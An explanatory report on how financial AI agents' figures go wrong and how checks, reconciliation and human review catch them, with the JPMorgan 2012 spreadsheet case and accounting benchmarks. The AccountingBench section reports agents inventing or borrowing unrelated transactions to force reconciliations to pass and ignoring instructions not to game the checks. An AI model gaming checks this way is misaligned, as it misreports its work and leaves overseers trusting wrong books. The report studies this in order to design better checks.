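# How Financial AI Agents' Numbers Are Checked and How Agents Recover from Failed Steps

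## How a financial agent produces a number, and where it can go wrong

A financial AI agent is a language model that works through a financial task in many steps, calling tools such as a document search, a spreadsheet or a code interpreter and reading the results. These agents now build valuation models, edit workbooks, post entries to company accounts and answer questions about annual reports. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the context, runs the tool calls, tracks the task and handles errors. The trajectory is the full record of steps, calls and results on one task. The agent usually finishes by giving a number with some prose around it. A wrong number generally looks just like a right one, and if it comes with no sign of trouble, it is called a silent error.

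### From a question to a figure

Suppose a user asks a financial agent how fast a company's revenue grew last year. The agent has to retrieve the right filings, extract total revenue for two years, calculate the growth rate and report it. If revenue was $480 million in fiscal 2024 and $540 million in fiscal 2025, growth is (540 − 480) / 480, or 12.5%.

In retrieval, the agent might use the fiscal 2023 report as the "previous year", with revenue of $450 million, and get growth of 20%. In extraction, it might have the right reports but compare 2025 product revenue, $500 million, with total revenue for 2024, and get 4.2%. In calculation, it might divide the increase by the new year's revenue instead of the old year's and get 11.1%. Or it might correctly get 12.5% but write that revenue fell by 12.5%. A reader who does not already know the company has no reason to doubt any of these answers.

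Real agent runs contain all four kinds of mistake. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 agent runs with wrong answers from a public dataset of financial-analysis questions. One agent, asked how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed, queried the table for total income before tax instead of income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. Another compared Walmart's concentration ratio for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. An agent measuring the significance of one Caterpillar segment divided by total company revenue and got 19.1%, although it had also retrieved the correct denominator, reportable-segment revenue, which gives 17.5%. In the Citibank case, the agent correctly computed the effect of lower rates on pension expense as −27 + 21 = −6, but reported a $6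 million increase.

### Kinds of wrong number

For checking, the type of mistake matters more than the stage at which it enters. An arithmetic error is a wrong result from the right inputs and formula. A wrong input is a figure from the wrong company, period or table row. A wrong formula or definition produces a number that measures something other than what was asked for, even if the inputs and arithmetic are correct. An omission leaves out something that belongs in the number. A unit error confuses thousands with millions, dollars with euros, or a ratio with a percentage.

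*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), written at the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, catalogues errors that four chatbots made when asked to score Spanish shares over ten months. The errors included using the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group, combining 2025 earnings per share with a 2024 share price, adding debt in dollars to market value in euros, treating a single absolute figure as a measure of earnings growth, and entering missing earnings as zero. A weighted score that should have been 0.56 came out as 0.71. One model flagged its return on equity as wrong but still used it. The paper gives no error rates, on the grounds that they depend too much on the prompt and the model, but it reports that the models were much better at the end of the ten months than at the start.

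Guan and colleagues attributed 145 of their 190 wrong runs (76.3%) to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 (16.8%) to a wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation, and only two (1.1%) to errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. The 76% is a rough figure because the evidence category is very wide and a single language-model call assigned each label, with no human check. Two other papers give some support for the low share of arithmetic errors. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test on financial documents with images and tables, pure computation accounted for 5 of 100 errors. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), 35 of 50 wrong answers applied the wrong formula or contract rule and 7 were calculation errors, several of them miscounted days.

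*CIFQA* (2026) concludes the opposite, that "arithmetic hallucination" is the main source of error in answering financial queries. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *CIFQA* counts choosing the wrong interest rate and mishandling the calendar as arithmetic failures, along with numerical drift over several steps, but nearly any other paper would classify a wrong interest rate as a wrong input. The mix of errors also varies with the task. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) found few extraction errors at any level of difficulty, but more formula errors on harder problems.

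Whatever the true share of arithmetic errors, they are easy to fix by having the model write a short program and letting a computer run it. But the computer takes the inputs and the formula as given. A program that evaluates (540 − 450) / 450 always returns 20%, which is still the wrong answer. A program that sums a range one row too short adds those rows correctly but returns the wrong total. The Citibank agent went wrong after the calculation, so re-running it would not have helped. In *CIFQA*, ordinary code does all the calculating, and the remaining errors include mistakes in extracting the figures and in routing the question.

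Comparing digits with the source has the same limit, since a figure can match the filing exactly and still belong to the wrong account. A value check, which tests whether a number's digits and arithmetic match its source, is therefore different from a binding check, which tests whether the number refers to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope.

### What balanced books prove

Agents that work inside a company's accounts come under a much older form of checking. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as debits and credits of equal total. A debit increases an asset or an expense; a credit increases a liability, the owners' equity or income. A company that pays $2,000 in cash for a laptop debits its equipment account by $2,000 and credits its cash account by $2,000. That record is a journal entry, and the ledger is the full set of accounts that such entries feed. Because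 each entry balances, total debits equal total credits across the whole ledger, and a second equality holds as well:

Assets = Liabilities + Equity

If either equality fails, there is a mistake somewhere, but both can hold even when the books are wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper debits the laptop to office supplies, an expense. Debits still equal credits, but equipment and profit are both $2,000 too low. The books also balance if the bookkeeper types $200 instead of $2,000 on both sides, swaps the debit and the credit, forgets the purchase, or makes two unrelated mistakes that cancel out. Someone under pressure to close the books can also force the totals to agree by adding a plug, an adjusting amount with no transaction behind it.

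Reconciliation is a stronger test because it uses a record from outside the ledger. In a bank reconciliation, the bookkeeper compares the ledger's cash account with the bank statement and explains each difference. If the ledger shows $32,000 and the bank shows $35,000, a $3,000 cheque that a supplier has not yet cashed would explain the gap. Reconciliation would reveal a forgotten payment or a mistyped amount, but not the laptop recorded under office supplies, since $2,000 left the bank either way. People are less likely to notice errors in their own entries, and AccountingCoach's *Introduction to Bank Reconciliation* lists regular reconciliation by an independent person among a company's controls over cash.

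### Checks and verdicts

In a self-check, a model reviews its own answer. An independent check uses a different reasoner, different evidence or a different method. In a deterministic check, ordinary code runs a test that always gives the same result for the same input, such as whether debits equal credits.

These labels overlap. Re-running an agent's own formula on its own inputs is deterministic, but it provides no independent evidence about the inputs. An LLM judge, a second language model asked to accept or reject the first model's output, reasons separately, but if both models read the same wrong table, they may well agree. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) says the central difficulty of verification is that the checker often shares the worker's information. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable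 and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie et al., 2004), the standard reference on the subject, lists among the limits of fault tolerance the case where a designer assumes components will fail independently but they fail together.

Guan and colleagues define three verdicts a checker can return. *Accept* means the evidence supports the claim on every test that applies, *reject* means a test has proved a violation, and *abstain* means the checker could not establish the proof it needed. Abstaining keeps missing evidence separate from evidence of a mistake, but it leaves work for a person.

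Three measures describe how a checker performs. Suppose a checker reviews 100 answers, 60 of them correct. It accepts 50, of which 45 are correct; rejects 30, of which 6 are correct; and abstains on 20. Its coverage, the share of answers it accepts or rejects, is 80%. Its accepted-claim precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects, is 6 out of 60, or 10%. A checker can achieve high precision by abstaining on or rejecting many answers, so precision means little without the other two measures.

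### Faults and recovery

Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the presumed cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver. In the revenue example, the fault could be a vague search query, the error could be the $450 million in the agent's working notes, and the failure could be the 20% in the client's report. If someone corrects the notes in time, the error doesn't lead to a failure.

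After something has gone wrong there are three basic responses. A retry carries out the step again. A rollback restores the agent or the system to an earlier saved state. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one that nobody can undo, such as a journal entry that reverses a mistaken posting. (Avižienis and his co-authors use the word differently, for redundancy that masks an error.)

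If a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, a retry pays twice unless the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system carry out the request only once. Rolling back the agent's memory does not reverse a payment it has already made.

### Small error rates over many steps

Longer tasks are more likely to contain an error. If a task has N necessary steps, each independently correct with probability p, the chance that all of them are correct is p^N. At 99% per step, the chance that 50 steps are all correct is about 60% (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). If a check catches and repairs 80% of the errors as they occur, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 50 steps are correct rises to about 90% (0.998^50 ≈ 0.905).

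| Steps | 99% reliable per step | Same, with 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |

Wang and colleagues point out that, without the check, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. The check moves that point to 347 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes more generally that small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. It also shows that step accuracy changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the assumption behind this calculation does not hold.

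Errors at different steps may not be independent, which can lower or raise the chance that a run succeeds. One error may cause others, because the agent goes on reasoning from a wrong figure. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But errors may also be concentrated in a few bad runs, leaving fewer in the rest. At the extreme, 99% reliability per step could mean that one run in a hundred gets every step wrong and the other 99 get every step right, so that 99% of runs succeed however long they are.

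*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found something of this second kind when testing 19 models on chains of linked requests to web services. Multiplying the pass rates for the individual subtasks predicted that 41.4% of 20-subtask chains would pass, but 74.4% did. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps it depends on. The rest probably arises because a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) accordingly treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an established law, and suggests that runs may instead fall into two groups, those that go fine and those that derail badly.

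The simple formula also treats every error as final. Wang and colleagues instead model a run as clean, contaminated or lost for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. With no recovery, about 10% of runs are not yet lost after 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, that rises to about 60%. The inputs are made up for illustration, but the results show how much a run's survival depends on noticing an error while it can still be repaired.

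The 80% repair rate also relies on an independence assumption, that every error has the same chance of detection. Real checks catch some kinds of error reliably and others never. Suppose an agent's errors followed the mix that Guan and colleagues found, and its only check repaired every error of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity, which make up 1.1% of the total. The chance of a clean run over 50 steps would rise from 60.5% to 60.8%.

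## The cost of an undetected error: JPMorgan's 2012 risk spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. While the losing position grew, the bank measured its risk with a spreadsheet that contained a wrong formula. An internal task force reconstructed the episode in a January 2013 report, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did the same in a March 2013 report. The case predates AI agents, but arithmetic checks cannot find this kind of error, and few spreadsheet errors have such a full public record.

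### The new risk model

The loss arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. Its London traders held positions so large that the market nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale. The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95% of trading days. VaR does not measure how large losses could be on the other 5% of days. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* raised this weakness soon after the bank first disclosed the losses.

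In January 2012 the office's VaR went over its limit. The office's staff thought the existing VaR model overstated the risk, and a modeler in London had been working on a replacement. The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of the month. According to the Senate report, the office's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million, back under the limit. Over the first quarter the traders increased the net face value of the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion.

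JPMorgan first published a VaR of $67 million for that quarter. In May it went back to the old model and, as GlobalCapital reported, restated the figure as $129 million.

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next, according to the task force's description quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The bank had approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, but the office never did.

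### A sum in place of an average

After the losses, the Model Review Group re-examined the model and found several errors. *The Importance of Excel* (2013), a post by the law professor James Kwak on the blog The Baseline Scenario, describes the most striking one from the appendix to the task force's report. The spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in certain rates by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. The rates were hazard rates and correlation estimates, according to a passage from the same appendix quoted by the spreadsheet podcast Dear Analyst. A hazard rate is the rate of default that market prices imply for a borrower.

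Intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. The relative change should be the difference, 10, divided by the average, 105, which is 9.5%. The spreadsheet divides by the sum, 210, and gives 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the spreadsheet's answer is always half what it should be.

Volatility measures how widely such changes spread, so halving every change halves the volatility. Suppose a portfolio loses $1 million for each 1% move in a rate, and the rate's daily changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4%. Its 95% VaR is about 1.645 × 4 × $1 million, or $6.6 million. With the wrong formula, it would be $3.3 million.

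The published VaR also roughly halved, but the error may not explain the whole drop, because the new model was meant to give a lower figure even without it. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the model's volatility estimates and lowered VaR by an unknown amount. It could not tell whether the error affected every instrument, and changes in correlation would have offset some of the effect.

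The error was in the formula, so a value check would not have detected it. Someone testing the formula on 100 and 110 would have found the mistake in a minute.

### How much of the loss the error explains

Neither investigation estimated the error's share of the blame as a percentage. The task force listed the flawed approval and operation of the model last among its five main findings. The first two were poor judgment within the investment office and scrutiny that had not kept up with the complexity of its trades. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a summary from the previous July, opened with the same two points.

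The ranking comes from an interested party. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the report an inside job and noted that it described its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions he had already reached about himself. A bank might also prefer to blame one unit's traders and managers rather than its central model reviewers.

The Senate report is more useful here because the subcommittee had no reason to protect the bank. It was much harsher on the bank's conduct, including how traders priced their own positions favourably to hide losses. It too treated the VaR model as one failure among several. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. By early March, another of the bank's risk measures had shown that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year.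 That estimate was almost exactly right, but the office's risk staff dismissed it.

The formula error made a dangerous position look safer and gave the traders room under a limit that might otherwise have constrained them. A correct formula would have produced one more warning, but the office was already ignoring hundreds, so it is doubtful that the traders would have respected the limit.

### Why the bank's review missed it

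JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, was responsible for approving models before anyone used them. Its reviewers noticed that the process was manual and prone to error, but approved the model on the promise that the process would be automated, and did not enforce that promise. They asked for only limited testing against past results and, in the task force's view, did not analyse the test results enough.

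The modeler also reported to a trader whose trading the model would constrain. That trader pushed for the model's approval and, a week before it came, told the modeler by email to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

The task force could not establish when the error entered the calculation, so it may not have been in the spreadsheet that the reviewers examined in January. Staff were rebuilding the figures by hand, so the version in use in March could have differed from the one reviewed. Approving a model once doesn't protect against mistakes that people make while running it.

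Finally, the error gave the office's staff the result they expected and wanted. They believed the old model overstated risk, so a much lower VaR looked like an improvement. According to Business Insider, Kwak argues that banks act on spreadsheet mistakes that overstate risk but can miss those that understate it. If the formula had doubled the VaR, the traders would probably have found the error themselves within days.

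### How well people inspect spreadsheets

Even an unhurried reviewer with the right file might have missed the formula. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 management information systems undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They inspected it alone, then again in groups of three, and Panko took steps to stop them from rushing. Individuals caught 63% of the errors, about five of the eight, and groups caught 83%.

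The groups caught more errors than individuals did because they pooled what their members had already found, not because they found new errors together. If each of three people independently had a 63% chance of catching any given error, at least one of them would catch it 95% of the time (1 − 0.37³ ≈ 0.95). The actual figure was 12 points lower, probably because some errors were hard for everyone to catch, which limits how much extra reviewers help.

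A later count of eight laboratory experiments, with 982 participants, also found that people detected 63% of planted errors. Earlier studies had shown that reviewers miss many errors even when looking for them, so Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, had 113 MBA students search for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet, presented in five formats. Most participants in these experiments were students, and professionals may do better. But the participants also had short spreadsheets and knew they were looking for errors, while a reviewer at work often has a large file and expects it to be right.

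People also make many errors when they build spreadsheets. Across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 participants worked alone, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, a spreadsheet with 50 cells would have an 86% chance of containing at least one. One inspector who catches 63% of errors would reduce that chance to 52%, and a group that catches 83% would reduce it to 28%.

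Researchers in this field distinguish between "Eureka" errors, which are easy to prove once someone notices them, and "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to prove even to a colleague. The JPMorgan formula was a Eureka error. A forecast that assumes too much growth is closer to a Cassandra error, since its author can always defend it. Extra reviewers help most with Eureka errors, because anyone who finds one can prove it to the rest of the group.

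### Separating the preparer from the approver

Accountants have long used an organisational version of this. One person prepares a payment, a journal entry or a model, and a different person must approve it before it takes effect. This practice is known as segregation of duties, maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. It makes fraud harder because two people have to cooperate, and it lets the second person catch honest mistakes that the first one missed.

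How much approval helps depends on what the approver does. An approver who opens the invoice and compares it with the entry has independent evidence. One who reads only the preparer's summary has little chance of noticing a wrong input, and one who clicks "approve" on 200 entries at the end of the month provides almost no benefit. The approver must also be free to refuse. JPMorgan's model reviewers were in a separate group, but pressure from the trading side still seems to have affected their work.

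Some evidence supports keeping the preparer and the approver apart until each has finished. In one experiment, 59 experienced data-processing professionals tested a small program by seven methods. In the most effective methods, pairs worked independently and then combined their findings. An approver who starts from the preparer's explanation loses some of that independence.

When an AI agent is the preparer, the obvious approver is a person. In June 2026, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales published advice for that person, *How to identify AI errors in financial models*, which recommends treating an AI-built model as a draft. It draws on Ian Schnoor, executive director of the Financial Modeling Institute, who thinks AI tools became capable of building strong models in February 2026.

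The checklist covers three broad areas:

- Structure: missing sections, hidden sheets, rows and columns, and links to other files.
- Formulas: typed-in numbers inside formulas, overlong formulas, and formulas that change from one period to the next, a fault for which it calls AI "notorious".
- Plausibility: a balance sheet forced to balance with a plug, debt or assets that go negative by mistake, excessive depreciation, and revenue beyond what the company could produce.

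Reviewers should also confirm that the financial model's built-in checks work in every forecast period, not just the first year, and should look for themselves instead of relying on the AI's assurance. Schnoor describes asking an AI about external links and getting a wrong answer. When he corrected it, the AI agreed that he was right. Reviewers can also ask the same question in different words and compare the answers, though an AI can make the same mistake twice.

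This is sensible expert advice, but ICAEW gives no figures for how many errors a reviewer using the list would catch. Most of the items would not have caught the JPMorgan error, because a formula that divides by the sum in every row is short, consistent and free of typed-in numbers. To find the error, the reviewer has to know what the formula is meant to calculate and work through an example, so Schnoor's insistence that users already understand modelling matters more than any single item on the list.

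### AI errors that reach readers

Surveys suggest that wrong AI output already gets past companies' reviews, although they give little information about how often this happens or what it costs. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them senior executives. Of the executives, 26% said internal audits had "detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members". Workiva sells software for producing and auditing company reports, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

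The wording is broad enough to cover both a mistake in a published annual report and one in a board paper that a director corrected at the meeting. It doesn't separate wrong numbers from wrong sentences, or agents from simple chatbots. It also counts only errors that audits found, so companies with better auditors could look worse. The 26% is a share of respondents, not the share of reports that contain errors.

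News coverage disagrees on whether the executives said the errors had reached outsiders or the board. The sponsor's release says they had, and Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports the same. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, reported that audits had caught the mistakes first.

In the same survey, 84% of executives were confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report without human review. According to Accounting Today, 45% were very confident and 39% somewhat confident. But 89% of the 367 investors Workiva polled were concerned about AI accuracy in company disclosures, and 47% said they actively looked for AI errors in them, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

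The best-known estimate of losses from AI comes from the accounting firm EY's survey of 975 executives at companies with annual sales above $1 billion. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) puts the combined losses at $4.4 billion. Nearly every company that had introduced AI reported some initial loss, often from compliance failures, flawed outputs, bias or setbacks to sustainability goals. The total is an estimate from an anonymised survey. It covers AI of every kind and includes losses from causes other than flawed outputs.

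Neither survey establishes that an AI agent's wrong number caused a loss or a restatement of accounts. Establishing this would take a record like the one in the JPMorgan case, which let investigators trace a specific formula to a specific risk figure. Even with emails, spreadsheets and testimony, those investigators could not say how much of the loss the formula had caused.

### From wrong claims to wrong memos

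A more direct way to find errors is to generate documents and check them against their sources. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. Each system received official documents, such as the quarterly filing and the earnings release. A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents, after checking that the company, period, definition and units matched. It marked a claim as refuted only if matching evidence directly contradicted it.

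Depending on the system, between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims were refuted, but between 37% and 41% of memos contained at least one refuted claim. The memos had around 50 to 60 claims each, so small error rates add up, as they do over the steps of a long task. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a memo of n claims would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the error rate per claim. Luo and colleagues use this formula only to explain the effect, not to predict their results. Putting their averages into it shows how much the errors cluster.

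| System | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos with an error, if errors were independent | Memos with an error, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen (3.8-flash) | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% |

Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of memos with errors, because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Its memos with errors contained three refuted claims on average, compared with about one and a half for the other agents, and 25 of them contained six or more. One repeated mistake probably explains part of this concentration. In 132 of its 402 refuted claims, Codex stated that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. It made this mistake in three sections of a memo on Home Depot, about comparable sales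 growth, which the earnings release gave as 0.8%.

Wrong numerical values were the most common kind of refuted claim for all four systems, ranging from 61% for Codex to 88% for DeepSeek. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely also found binding errors, such as treating operating cash flow as free cash flow. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending.

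Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, so removing false alarms would lower the share of affected memos by only a few percentage points. It is less clear how many errors the program missed. The paper describes an audit of claims that the program had marked as verified, but the results are blank placeholders. The program also left between 5% and 11% of claims unresolved, including some about events after the reporting period, and did not count them as errors. Some refuted claims may be trivial, so the share of memos that would mislead an investor may be lower than the 37–41% that contain an error.

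Spot checks are not much help to a reader. If a 50-claim memo has one error, a reader who checks ten claims at random has a 20% chance of checking the one that is wrong.

### When a check pays

Since checking everything is expensive, a company has to decide which checks are worth their cost. A check pays when the losses it prevents exceed what it costs to run, including time spent on false alarms:

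e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × f × h

Here e is the share of numbers that are wrong, d is the share of wrong numbers that the check detects, and L is the average loss from an undetected one. The cost of checking one number is c, the false alarm rate is f, and the cost of investigating a false alarm is h. The formula assumes that someone corrects every detected error in time and at negligible cost.

The detection rates in this example are Panko's, and the other figures are illustrative. Suppose 2% of an agent's valuation figures are wrong and each error costs $50,000. A reviewer charges $200 per figure, catches 63% of the errors, and questions 10% of the correct figures, which cost $300 each to resolve.

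Prevented loss: 0.02 × 0.63 × $50,000 = $630

Cost: $200 + 0.98 × 0.10 × $300 = $229

The check saves much more than it costs. It would no longer be worth running if the agent's error rate fell below about 0.7% or the average loss fell below about $18,000. False alarms add only $29 here, but they can make up most of the cost when the checker is cheap and flags a lot of correct work, as some model checkers do.

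A group of three reviewers would catch 83% of errors, compared with 63% for one reviewer. This would prevent another $200 of loss per figure, but the two extra reviewers would cost at least $400. The larger group is worth paying for only if an average error costs more than $100,000. An automatic test that costs one cent and catches only 1% of errors is still worth running, because it prevents $10 of loss per figure.

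Averages can be misleading, however, because the errors that cost most may be the hardest to detect. Suppose the 2% consists of two kinds of error. Typing mistakes affect 1.9% of figures, cost $1,000 each, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. Wrong formulas affect 0.1%, cost $1 million each, and the reviewer catches 20%. The average detection rate is then 77% and the average loss is about $51,000, which would suggest that the check prevents $785 of loss per figure. Calculating each kind separately gives a very different answer:

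0.019 × 0.80 × $1,000 + 0.001 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $15 + $200 = $215

That is less than the $229 cost, so this check is no longer worth running. A cheaper, narrower check might be. If testing each formula on a pair of simple numbers cost $20 per figure and caught half of the wrong formulas, it would prevent $500 of loss even if it caught no typing mistakes.

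## Closing the books: AccountingBench and APEX-Accounting

At the end of each month, a company's accountants close its books by completing the month's ledger, checking it against outside records and producing the financial statements. Two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing models, have tested agents on this work. The New York research team Penrose published AccountingBench in July 2025. A year later Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, published APEX-Accounting with the finance software company Ramp.

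### The monthly close

The bookkeeper first records the month's transactions, such as customer payments, card purchases, payroll and supplier bills, and assigns each to an account. The bookkeeper then adjusts for costs and income that belong to the month but are paid or received in another. If a lawyer does $5,000 of work for the company in March and bills for it in April, the March books need an accrual, an entry that records the $5,000 as an expense and as a liability. Next, the bookkeeper reconciles cash to the bank statement, and other accounts to records such as the payroll provider's. Finally, the accountants produce the income statement and the balance sheet. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so mistakes carry forward.

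Suppose a company pays $12,000 on January 1 for a year of insurance. It should record the payment as an asset, prepaid insurance, and move $1,000 into expenses each month, but an agent records the whole $12,000 as a January expense.

| Month | Error in the month's profit | Error in assets at month-end |
|---|---|---|
| January | $11,000 too low | $11,000 too low |
| February | $1,000 too high | $10,000 too low |
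| March | $1,000 too high | $9,000 too low |
| December | $1,000 too high | none |

The bank reconciliation passes every month because $12,000 did leave the bank. Profit for the full year is also right, although every monthly figure is wrong. If someone posts the usual $1,000 insurance charge in February, the empty prepaid account drops to −$1,000, and whoever closes February has to search January's entries to find out why. If they adjust February instead of correcting January, the books contain two errors.

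A wrong category can also lead to later errors. In AccountingBench, Claude recorded a bill from Vercel, a web hosting company, as a software subscription. Hosting is part of the cost of delivering the company's product, so the bill belonged in cost of goods sold. The mistake doesn't change total profit, but it makes gross profit, which is revenue minus cost of goods sold, too high. An agent that later looks up how the company usually categorizes Vercel bills may find this entry and repeat the mistake.

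General-purpose models were poor at this classification in 2025. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test by the accounting software company Digits on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None of the 19 models got above 70% accuracy. Digits' own system did better, though Digits had an obvious interest in that result. One of the system's methods was to block any category not in the client's list of accounts.

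### AccountingBench: a year of one company's records

Penrose used a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The records came from Stripe for customer payments, Ramp for cards, Rippling for payroll and Mercury for banking, according to a team member's launch post reproduced on frontpage, a copy of the forum Hacker News. The agents had to close the books month by month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

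Team members explained the set-up in a discussion on frontpage. The ledger held eight months of earlier transactions, which the agents could use as a guide. They could query the data, run Python code and write their own tools. The harness cleared each agent's working context every month, but the agent could still look up its past decisions, adjustments and comments.

The strongest models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, typically had balances within 1% of the CPA's after the first month. Their accuracy stayed reasonably good for the first few months and then declined, until overall balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. Some other models stopped before finishing. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted only the run with the best final accuracy, so typical runs may have been much less accurate.

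According to the team, the first month was easier because the opening balances were clean and the agents could copy the treatment of similar past transactions. Later, the agents faced the results of their own mistakes. In one case, the opening balance of a bank account differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000, a gap that a simple check would catch. The agents could retrieve the relevant records but could not make sense of them. They tended either to do nothing or to make one quick pass that left duplicates in place, so the next month started from an even worse position.

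Running out of context cannot be the whole explanation, since the harness reset the context every month. The team also noticed that when a tool failed two or three times, Claude tended to stop using it for the rest of the session. In a couple of early runs, Claude fixed the bug in its Python code but never ran the corrected version, and went back to querying the database.

These models are now well over a year old, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of how current agents would perform. How these older models got past the checks is of more lasting interest.

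### Entries invented to satisfy a reconciliation

AccountingBench required agents to reconcile the ledger with the account statements and identify the transactions behind any difference. The agents kept passing these checks while their books got worse.

They did so partly by cheating. Penrose's report, as quoted by a reader in the discussion, describes agents "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". In a log quoted by another reader, an agent writes that the sign errors are getting too complex and decides to "find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Penrose had told the agents not to game the checks. According to a team member, this reduced the behaviour at first, but the models eventually ignored the instruction. The evidence shows that agents forced reconciliations to pass, but not how often.

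Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave like this. Several readers disagreed, and one pointed out that bookkeepers routinely create entries to make accounts reconcile. These entries, called plugs, do have a long history, but a bookkeeper who invents a supplier instead of labeling the entry "unexplained difference" leaves a reviewer nothing to investigate.

An invented entry can always make this kind of check pass. Suppose an agent records a $3,000 sale twice, so the ledger shows $53,000 in cash and the bank shows $50,000. The agent then posts $3,000 of fictitious bank fees. Cash now matches the bank and profit is correct, but revenue and expenses are both $3,000 too high. The fictitious fees have also removed the mismatch, which was the only clue to the duplicate sale.

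A passed check is stronger evidence that the books are correct when wrong books rarely pass it. Suppose half of an agent's closes are correct, all the correct ones pass, and 10% of the wrong ones pass by luck. A close that passes then has a 91% chance of being correct (0.5 / 0.55). Now suppose the agent forces a match in 80% of the cases that would otherwise fail. Wrong books then pass 82% of the time, and the chance that a passing close is correct falls to 55% (0.5 / 0.91), only slightly better than the 50% chance without the check, even though the check itself hasn't changed.

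A better check would rely on data that the agent cannot change. Code could require every cash entry to cite a transaction in the bank's export, which would stop the fictitious fee. An agent could get around this by citing a real but unrelated transaction, so the code would also have to compare dates and amounts and check that no transaction was cited twice. The January insurance payment would still pass all of these checks.

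### APEX-Accounting: ten simulated companies

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fictional companies instead of a single real one. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote its 160 tasks. Of these, 61 are reconciliations, 45 involve schedules and accruals, 28 ask for explanations of differences from a budget or an earlier period, and 26 involve entering transactions. The agent gets a short request and has to find the files it needs, an average of 7.5 per task.

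APEX-Accounting freezes each company at one month-end, so an agent never has to work from its own earlier close. A good score would therefore not show that agents have overcome the slow deterioration seen in AccountingBench.

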